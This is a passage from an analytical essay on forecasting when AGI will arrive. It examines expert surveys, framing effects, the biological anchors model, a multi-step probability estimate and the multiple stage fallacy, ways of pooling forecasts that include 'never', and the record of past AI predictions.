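In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and full automation of labour should be possible no later than HLMI.

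AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so this gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. But two large random groups from the same profession should hold nearly the same beliefs, which means something in the questions must have changed the answers.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that respondents gave full automation a later date because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording contradicts this, since both questions included the instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

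Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two other differences. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That assumption could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and interpolating linearly gives about 30% by 2037. The assumption could explain the whole gap only if respondents saw a two-in-three chance of major disruption to science within fourteen years.

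The other difference is in the questions that came before the main one. The full-automation group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This gave them a specific hard case to consider when they reached the main question, while the HLMI group had only the phrase "every task". The added detail might have made the answers either more accurate or less, as with the causes of death in Tversky and Koehler's experiment.

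The gap suggests that most respondents worked out a date when asked, using whatever the question brought to mind, rather than reporting one they already had. A forecaster who quotes only the HLMI date is therefore choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Katja Grace (2022) acknowledged that the 2022 figure "biasedly" leaves out the full-automation answers. A forecaster who gave both questions equal weight would put the probability for 2037 at about 20%, halfway between 30% and 10%.

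### Naming a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half were given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability of HLMI within each. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers in either form. If she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" when given 50%, and "50%" when given 20 years.

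In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for people who named years and 34 years away (2057) for people who named probabilities. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. Sarma and colleagues say that framing can shift estimates under the same definition by ten to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap in 2023.

One possible explanation is that people asked for a 50% date start with the date that seems most natural and don't adjust it enough for delays, while people asked for the probability within ten or twenty years may be reluctant to give a high number to such a large change so soon. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and the combined date of 2047 depends partly on how many people received each one.

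This problem affects comparisons between surveys less than it affects the dates themselves. If a question format makes answers too late by a similar amount each time, the error mostly cancels when a forecaster compares surveys. Even the format that produces later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 (34 years) than both formats combined gave in 2022 (37 years). So AI researchers almost certainly came to expect HLMI sooner, even if 2047 is a poor summary of when they expected it.

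Framing can matter far more when the probabilities are small. In a separate study of the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, and their median was 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts defends its own figures in the *FAQ* on its methods by noting that four versions of its extinction question all produced medians of 5% or 10%. The answers therefore did not depend on small changes in wording, but all four versions used percentages, so the agreement is weak evidence of what researchers would have answered in odds. Similar caution applies to a survey that gives AGI a 2% or 3% chance within the next year or two.

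### Müller and Bostrom's "never" box

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing, using the milder definition, under which a machine can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. For each probability, respondents could enter a year or tick a box marked "never", an option that a question offering only years does not give to people who think AGI may never come. Like AI Impacts, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

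| Probability of HLMI | Median year | Respondents who ticked "never" (of 170) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 (1%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 (4%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 (16%) |

Respondents who ticked "never" for 90% meant that their probability of HLMI would stay below 90% however long people waited, not necessarily that HLMI was impossible. Since they were assuming that research would continue, the most likely reason for this answer was doubt about whether HLMI is feasible. About one respondent in six ticked "never" for 90%, and only one in 25 ticked it for 50%.

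Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians. This hardly affects the 50% date, because only seven people answered "never" for it. The 90% date, 2075, is the median answer of the 142 people who expected the probability ever to reach 90%. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median for the whole group falls at about the 60th percentile of those 142 answers, which must be 2075 or later.

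### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them two questions about AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes:

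1. What is the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists?
2. If that happens, in what year will it happen?

AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article summarises the definition differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

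The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panelists would agree before 2100. If they do, the chance that they will have agreed is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A forecaster has to multiply each of these probabilities by 0.8 to get the overall chance by that date.

| By the end of | If a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
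| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050" leave out the answer to the first question. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. Superforecasters also answered 80% to the first question, and their conditional median was 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by that year.

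These conversions are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panelist | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if so | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the median of the three overall forecasts is 16%. Real panels are larger and probably less extreme, so the error should be smaller. The institute could remove the error by multiplying each panelist's own answers together before taking the median.

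The experts were also forecasting when a majority of panelists would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be later than its actual arrival. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that a majority might take several years to accept that a system meets the definition. In that case AGI would arrive somewhat earlier than the dates in the table. The remaining 20% combines the probability that AGI is infeasible with the probabilities that it arrives after 2100, that people could build it but don't, and that it exists without convincing a majority.

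The institute has itself confused a forecast of panelists' opinions with a probability. In the panel's first survey, the institute asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress best matched a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented the average answer of 23% for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", or because they saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would choose it. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The AGI question avoids this mistake because panelists estimate the probability of a majority.

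The panel's dates are later than those of AI Impacts, even though its standard should be easier to meet. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The institute's AGI does not have to do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person. Its median year is 2050, or about 2057 overall, against 2042 for HLMI. The institute also requires a product on the market and the agreement of a majority of panelists, and its respondents did not have to assume that science would continue without disruption. These conditions would push the date back, though they seem unlikely to outweigh the exclusion of all physical labour. The two groups of experts probably just have different views, or the questions made them think of different things.

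### Doubts about scaling

For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. When it asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

Like LeCun's objection, this figure concerns only one route to AGI, though people often cite it as evidence that experts don't expect AGI. Respondents may have expected a new method to succeed within ten years, in a century or never. Their answers also depend on what they took "current approaches" to include. Systems that learn by trial and error and reason at length before answering might count as scaled-up language models or as something new.

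A small poll shows how much answers about the feasibility and likelihood of AGI can differ. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it had not been trained for.

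| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| It will come within two years | 24.3% |
| It will come in three to five years | 19.4% |
| Nobody can build it | 3.9% |

In the same poll, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought that AGI existed already or would within five years. These shares add up to more than 118%, so at least 18% of respondents held both views. If none of them thought that AGI already existed and still needed a breakthrough, they expected both the breakthrough and AGI within five years.

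The poll is too small, and its selection of researchers too unclear, to show what the profession believes. But unlike the larger surveys, it includes direct answers on feasibility, and only four of the 103 respondents said that AGI can't be built.

### How much weight experts deserve

AI researchers have seen methods fail without publicity, and they know which problems remain unsolved despite years of work. They are therefore better placed than most people to notice an obstacle to AGI, and they should be useful judges of how close a particular ability is. Their advantage is probably smaller for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which also requires machines to do physical work such as surgery and wiring, and which depends on investment, energy and politics as well as research. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack skill in forecasting.

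The choice of experts also affects the result. People who think AI has a great future are more likely to enter the field and stay in it. In all three AI Impacts surveys up to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. The response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues checked whether people with unusual views were more likely to take part in the 2022 and 2023 surveys and found no large effect. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This eases the worry that enthusiasts dominate the survey, but it also means that most of the answers came from people who had not given the question much thought.

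Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts samples. These researchers may have seen the strongest systems before anyone else. But they also work for companies whose value depends on AI's prospects, so including more of them would add better information and also more respondents with a stake in a particular answer.

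Large samples don't remove these problems. Suppose individual answers typically differ from the average by 40 years. With the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023, the random error in the average is about 40/√1714, or one year. But a question format that moves everyone's answer by 17 years still moves the average by 17 years. The narrow confidence band around the 2023 curve reflects the number of respondents, not agreement among them.

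Surveying the same people repeatedly helps measure how opinions change over time. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question from the Forecasting Research Institute about how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Because the same people answered both times, the rise must reflect people changing their minds, though it can't show that they were right to do so.

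No one can yet check how accurate experts' forecasts of AGI are, at least under definitions that no system has clearly met. Their mixed record on other questions is only indirect evidence. The AI Impacts forecasts will also be difficult to score soon. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027, so its absence at the end of 2027 would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

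## Combining feasibility and timing in one probability

Studies of past research, measured trends and surveys mostly help a forecaster estimate G(t), the probability that AGI arrives by date t if it is feasible. To get F(t), the overall probability that it arrives by then, the forecaster also needs f, the probability that it is practically feasible. Forecasters estimate F(t) in several ways, and the choice of method can affect the result as much as the evidence does.

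### Keeping some probability for "infeasible"

A forecaster can start with a value for f and revise it as years pass without AGI. Let G be the probability that AGI would have arrived by now if it were feasible. Bayes's rule gives the revised value:

f′ = f(1 − G) / [f(1 − G) + (1 − f)].

The absence of AGI today was certain if AGI is infeasible, and had a probability of 1 − G if it is feasible. Its absence therefore lowers f sharply only if a feasible AGI would probably have arrived by now.

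Suppose she set f at 0.8 in 1956 and has counted 70 failed years by the end of 2026. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a feasible AGI had a 19% chance of arriving in that time. Her f becomes 0.8 × 0.81 / (0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2), or about 0.76. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, a feasible AGI had a 70/71 chance of arriving, or nearly 99%. Seventy failures would then be very unlikely if AGI were feasible, so her f drops to about 0.05.

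Both f and G have to reflect the failures. For the next ten years, the 1/300 version gives 0.76 × 2.6%, or 2%. Laplace's version gives 0.05 × 12%, or about 0.7%, so the more optimistic starting assumption yields the lower forecast. If she left f at 0.8 in Laplace's version, she would get 10%, which is about fifteen times too high.

Davidson calculated what happens if "AGI is impossible" gets a 20% weight in 1956:

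| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 | AGI by 2036 with no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036 with the 20% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

The last column rises, then falls because a high first-trial probability makes the failures count heavily against feasibility. In a reply to a reader, Davidson said that Laplace's rule would give a 92% weight on "impossible" by 2020 and a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. The formula gives 94% and about 1%, but this small difference doesn't affect his point.

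He considers these large shifts implausible and takes them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20. That seems right, because a long run of failures can mean that a goal is either hard or impossible. A forecaster who allows only "impossible" and "easy" can only shift probability toward "impossible" as failures accumulate. Suppose she instead starts with 20% on "infeasible", 40% on Laplace's rule and 40% on the 1/300 version. After 70 failures, Laplace's rule has about 1%, the 1/300 version has 61% and "infeasible" has 38%. Her f has fallen from 0.8 to 0.62, a much smaller drop than under Laplace's rule alone.

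The same formula applies to confident forecasts made today. Someone who sets f at 0.95 and G at 0.9 for 2040 should lower f to about 0.66 if 2040 ends without AGI. She could instead conclude that her timing was wrong, but only to the extent that she had given weight to a slower forecast in advance.

### Cotra's average over biological comparisons

Davidson's central forecast is a weighted average. He initially gave 30% weight to each of his three kinds of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. His colleague Ajeya Cotra also used a weighted average in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which in her model means a single trained system whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

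Cotra asked when a project could afford the computation needed to train such a system. Nobody knows how much that is, so she made six estimates based on biology. Epoch AI summarises them. The amounts below are the median of each estimate and assume 2020 algorithms.

| Comparison | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a human brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
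| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 65% for the three networks together |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome: a network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution: what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | — | 10% |

The three neural network estimates assume a system with about the processing power of a brain and the proportions of an ordinary artificial network. They differ in "horizon length", which is roughly how much experience the system needs before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes of experience, the medium one from there to about 12 days, and the long one from there to about 32 years. Cotra considered horizon length the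 largest source of uncertainty in the model.

She then projected how much computation a project could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

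If wᵢ is the weight on comparison i, and Aᵢ(t) is the probability that its requirement is affordable by date t, the model's forecast is

F(t) = w₁A₁(t) + w₂A₂(t) + … + w₆A₆(t).

Suppose that in some year the lifetime requirement is certainly affordable, the genome requirement has a 60% chance of being affordable, the neural network requirements average 50%, and the evolution requirement has a 5% chance. Multiplying each chance by the weight given to that requirement and adding the results gives 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.325 + 0.005, or 44%. Using her own inputs, Cotra got about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

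The weights must add up to 100% because the comparisons are competing estimates of the same quantity. The 10% on "none" covers the possibility that all six are far too low, so F(t) can never exceed 90%. That share resembles 1 − f but is not quite the same, because a requirement beyond all six comparisons might still be affordable in some later century, and an impossibly large requirement for training one big network would not rule out brain emulation or some other method.

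Those weights should also change if training runs exceed a requirement without producing transformative AI. If the lifetime comparison failed this way, its 5% would be spread over the others, and "none" would rise from 10% to 10.5%. If all three neural network comparisons failed as well, "none" would rise to 33%. As with Davidson's trials, failure is strong evidence against feasibility only after the likelier routes have been tried.

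Cotra thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated it in the long term, because researchers would probably find other methods. The model estimates when a project could first afford the training, which may be before anyone does it.

### Revisions to Cotra's model

In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She did so partly because she now thought AI would be transformative once it could automate most AI research, since this would speed up everything else. Part of the change therefore came from choosing an easier milestone. She also came to doubt that the first transformative systems would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the shorter horizons more plausible.

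Others changed the affordability side. In 2023 Davidson published a version in which AI helps to improve AI, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a later check by John Crox, who compared the inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With the newer figures, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

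That one growth rate can change the timing by about ten years. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon comparison requires 3 × 10³⁴. Closing that gap takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 11 years at 10.7-fold annual growth.

Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch's data suggest that their efficiency tripled each year. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, lowered its rate of progress because transformative AI seemed a harder target, and warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Alexander adds that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the model's date.

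The weights were therefore less important than they looked. They represented uncertainty about how much computation was needed, but Cotra used single values for some of the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, had called the model overconfident for this reason.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Multiplying the probabilities of a list of necessary steps can produce a much lower forecast. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be at work on a large scale by 2043,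 for less than $25 an hour.

They gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. The last column multiplies the estimates so far.

| Step | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
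| They invent cheap, good robots and build them in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| They greatly expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail the work | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail the work | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest estimate, for running costs, depends on how much computation a brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, partly because of research on the complexity of single neurons. They judged existing hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected at most a hundredfold improvement. Joseph Carlsmith, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a median of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Davidson uses. If Carlsmith's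 figure were right, the 100,000-fold gap would disappear.

The 0.4% estimate reflects little doubt about feasibility. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AGI is possible and think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100. Their forecast implies a very low G for 2043, under a definition that includes robots, factories and widespread use.

### How sensitive the product is

The ten estimates have a geometric mean of 0.58, so ten steps at 0.58 each would give the same product. Ten steps at 0.8 each would give 11%, and ten at 0.9 would give 35%. An even chance would require a geometric mean of about 0.93. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds", and ask whether theirs is still fair.

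Critics object first that the list counts some difficulties twice. One reader asked what the 60% for algorithms covered, since learning speed and running costs had their own steps. The reply was that it meant algorithms able to learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". But an algorithm that meets this condition has already overcome much of the difficulty in the next two steps, so the estimates for those steps should be higher than they would be for an algorithm that didn't have to meet it.

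Correlation between the steps can have a larger effect. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 26% chance. Each step then has a 58% chance overall, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.4%. The true chance that all ten succeed is about half of 0.9¹⁰, or 17%, because the chance of success at every step depends on whether AGI is easy or hard.

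Multiplying the estimates would still work if each one took the earlier successes into account. After one success, AGI is more likely to be the easy kind, so the probability should rise to 76% for the second step, 85% for the third, and toward 90% for later ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their estimates do this. They assume, for example, that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world does, but also runs a higher risk of war and regulation, which lowers the product.

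That reply is fair for the later steps but less convincing for the first three, which all depend heavily on how hard intelligence is to reproduce. The estimates for these three fall from 60% to 40% to 16%, even though success at one step should raise the probability of the next. The third step may be much harder than the first, but then the whole forecast depends on the disputed estimate of the brain's computation.

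A list of steps can also leave out other ways to succeed. Very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for cheaper chips, and AI that automated research could help design the robots. One reader compared the method to estimating the probability that the sum of five independent quantities will be above average by requiring each of them to be above average. If the quantities are distributed symmetrically, the correct probability is 1/2, because high values can offset low ones, but requiring all five to be above average gives 1/32.

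Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they kept the steps general and did not assume any particular algorithm. Their cost estimate allows for AGI that needs a ten-thousandth of a brain's computation or less. They require only one specific technology, computing with semiconductor transistors, which seems a safe assumption for 2043. Even so, a low product is sensitive to omitted routes. If some route outside the list had an independent 10% chance, the total would be 10.4%, and the ten steps would contribute little to it.

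### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls the general mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". He argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into stages, giving each a reasonable-sounding probability and multiplying the probabilities. They fail to adjust the probabilities of later stages for success in the earlier ones, they leave out alternative routes, and they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%.

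His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2% overall. But surviving the first few stages would have shown that Trump was stronger than Silver thought, so his chances at the later ones would have been much better than even. Trump won the nomination, though a single success doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong.

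A forecaster's reluctance to give probabilities near 100% lowers the total more as the list of steps gets longer. If the 60% for algorithms were divided into five smaller steps, they would have to average about 90% to leave the total unchanged. A forecaster who cautiously gave each step 75% would get 24% for algorithms, although she had learned nothing new about them.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also defend giving an estimate as low as 0.4%. They compare transformative AGI to one face of a weighted 20-sided die, for which 5% is a more natural starting guess than 50%. They list 20 ways for it not to arrive by 2043 and two ways for it to arrive, which gives a starting guess of 9%. They admit that someone who listed 20 ways for it to arrive and two ways for it not to could start from 91%. The comparison shows that a low estimate isn't necessarily overconfident, but it provides no support for 0.4%.

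The fallacy doesn't make every product wrong. A list of steps can remind a forecaster of a requirement she had overlooked, such as enough electricity. She can check the result by estimating the overall probability directly and asking which step explains any difference.

### What has changed by 2026

The evidence from 2026 is most relevant to the first three steps. GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games are a reason to raise the 60% for algorithms. Astra's efficiency in those games is also some evidence that AI can learn quickly. But games are much easier to practise than surgery or teaching, so this supports only a moderate increase in the 40% for learning quickly.

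AI systems now complete some software tasks that take professionals many hours, on hardware far short of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a brain-equivalent system would probably need. This counts against treating their brain-based estimate as a minimum for every kind of work, but it doesn't show what it would cost to run systems that do the remaining tasks reliably. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue also makes heavy investment in chips and power more likely, though it can't remove the practical limits on how fast people can build factories.

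Suppose a forecaster raises the first three estimates to 90%, 70% and 50%, and the one for chips and power to 80%. If she leaves the other six unchanged, the product is 5.7%, about fourteen times the original. Treating all four as certain would raise it only to 23%, because the robot step has a 60% chance and avoiding every kind of derailment has a 38% chance. Software tests provide little evidence about either. If her definition of AGI doesn't require physical work, she should drop the robot step, which raises the limit to 38%.

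More than three of the twenty years have also passed, which leaves less time for a war, a pandemic or a depression to stop the work. This justifies only a small increase in the last three estimates, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risks of war and engineered pandemics to grow as AGI gets closer.

### Carlsmith's single premise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith first circulated in 2021, combines feasibility and timing in one premise. The premise is that by 2070 it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the effects of gaining power. Carlsmith gave this a 65% chance. Advanced abilities here means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy, so a system could qualify without being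 AGI.

A single premise avoids many of the problems of a long list, because it doesn't matter which technical obstacle people overcome first, or whether strong algorithms make up for expensive chips. Carlsmith also separated whether people will be able to build such systems from whether they will have strong incentives to do so, which is his next premise. A ban that left the technology within reach would affect that later premise, but not the 65%.

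The single figure hides how much of the doubt concerns feasibility and how much concerns timing. Suppose two people both say 65%, for a system that people will build as soon as they can:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible at all (f) | 70% | 98% |
| By 2070, if feasible (G) | 93% | 66% |
| By 2070 (F) | 65% | 65% |
| f after 2070, if it has not arrived | 14% | 94% |

The last row follows from (f − F)/(1 − F). If 2070 passes without the system, the first person should almost give up on it, while the second should conclude that it is late. They should also react differently to news before then. A convincing proof that no physical obstacle exists could raise the first person's forecast to 93%, but the second person's only to 66%. A delay in building data centres would matter more to the second person, who assigns a good part of the remaining probability to dates after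 2070.

A forecaster can keep the advantages of a single premise and still report f alongside it. The Forecasting Research Institute comes close to this by asking first whether AGI will be recognised before 2100 and then when.

### Pooling forecasters who say "never"

Groups of forecasters often include someone who doesn't expect AGI at all. Suppose an optimist's median date is 2035, a moderate's is 2060, and a sceptic says "never". These answers can't be averaged, because "never" isn't a date. Replacing it with 2200 gives an average of 2098, and replacing it with 3000 gives 2365. Leaving the sceptic out gives about 2048, which ignores their view.

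The median is still 2060 if "never" counts as later than any year. But it would also be 2060 if the sceptic had said 2061, so the median doesn't reflect most of what the sceptic believes.

The better method is to ask each forecaster for the probability of AGI by several dates and average the answers for each date. The sceptic below follows Cromwell's rule by leaving a small chance of being wrong.

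| | By 2035 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Moderate | 10% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Average | 20% | 46% | 57% | 60% |

The group's average forecast reaches 50% in about 2075 but never rises above 60%, so it has no 90% date. If more of the group were sceptics, it might have no 50% date either, but its probabilities for each date would still be meaningful.

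As with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, each forecaster's f and G have to be multiplied before the answers are combined. Suppose all three forecasters think that people will eventually build AGI if it is feasible, so the probability that it is ever built equals f. The average f is 60% and the average G for 2060 is 71%. Multiplying these averages gives 42%, while averaging the forecasters' individual products gives 46%. The second figure is higher because the optimist has both the highest f and the highest G.

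Equal weights are reasonable only until there is evidence about who is right. Suppose 2060 passes without AGI, an outcome to which the optimist had given 15%, the moderate 50% and the sceptic 97%. Bayes's rule then raises the sceptic's weight from a third to 60%, and the group's probability that AGI will ever arrive falls from 60% to 26%. A single forecaster who reserves some probability for "infeasible" makes the same revision.

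Some forecasters instead multiply everyone's odds together and take the nth root, where n is the number of people. For 2060 this gives 36% rather than 46%, because extreme answers have more influence. If the sceptic's probability were exactly zero, the combined forecast would also be zero, whatever the others thought. The same change would lower an ordinary average by only one percentage point.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recommend a further step called extremizing, which moves a group's forecast closer to 0% or 100%. They cite Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting tournaments, where extremizing improved accuracy. If two advisers start from even odds and each reaches 70% from independent evidence, someone who knows both pieces should be about 84% confident. If the advisers have read the same report, the figure should stay at 70%. AGI forecasters often rely on the same few charts, surveys and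 models, so their agreement is a poor reason to extremize, and an average that includes a sceptic's "never" is better left unchanged.

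## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasters who have been right before deserve more weight than those who have been wrong, but this is hard to apply to AGI. Researchers can only score AGI forecasts whose dates have passed, and under most definitions all of those were too early. A forecast of 2060 may prove far too late, but it can't be counted as an error yet. To compare forecasters more fairly, researchers have to score their forecasts of smaller things, such as test results and company revenue.

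### Old predictions of AGI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, all made since 1950 and collected by two researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a survey.

Predicted dates for AGI clustered 16 to 25 years after the forecast. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert", 21 (34%) fell in that window, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made a typical prediction in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the research seem important but too distant to embarrass the forecaster during his career.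 Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data don't support another theory, that people predict AGI for about the time they expect to die.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were similar to those of the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasts shared the errors of the old ones. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because AGI did not exist in 2012 and any prediction whose date had passed by then had to be a failure. The failed group also could not have included a prediction made in 1960 that AGI would arrive in 2050, since that date had not yet passed.

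The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but it resulted from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and four others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

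Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

| Group | AGI 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

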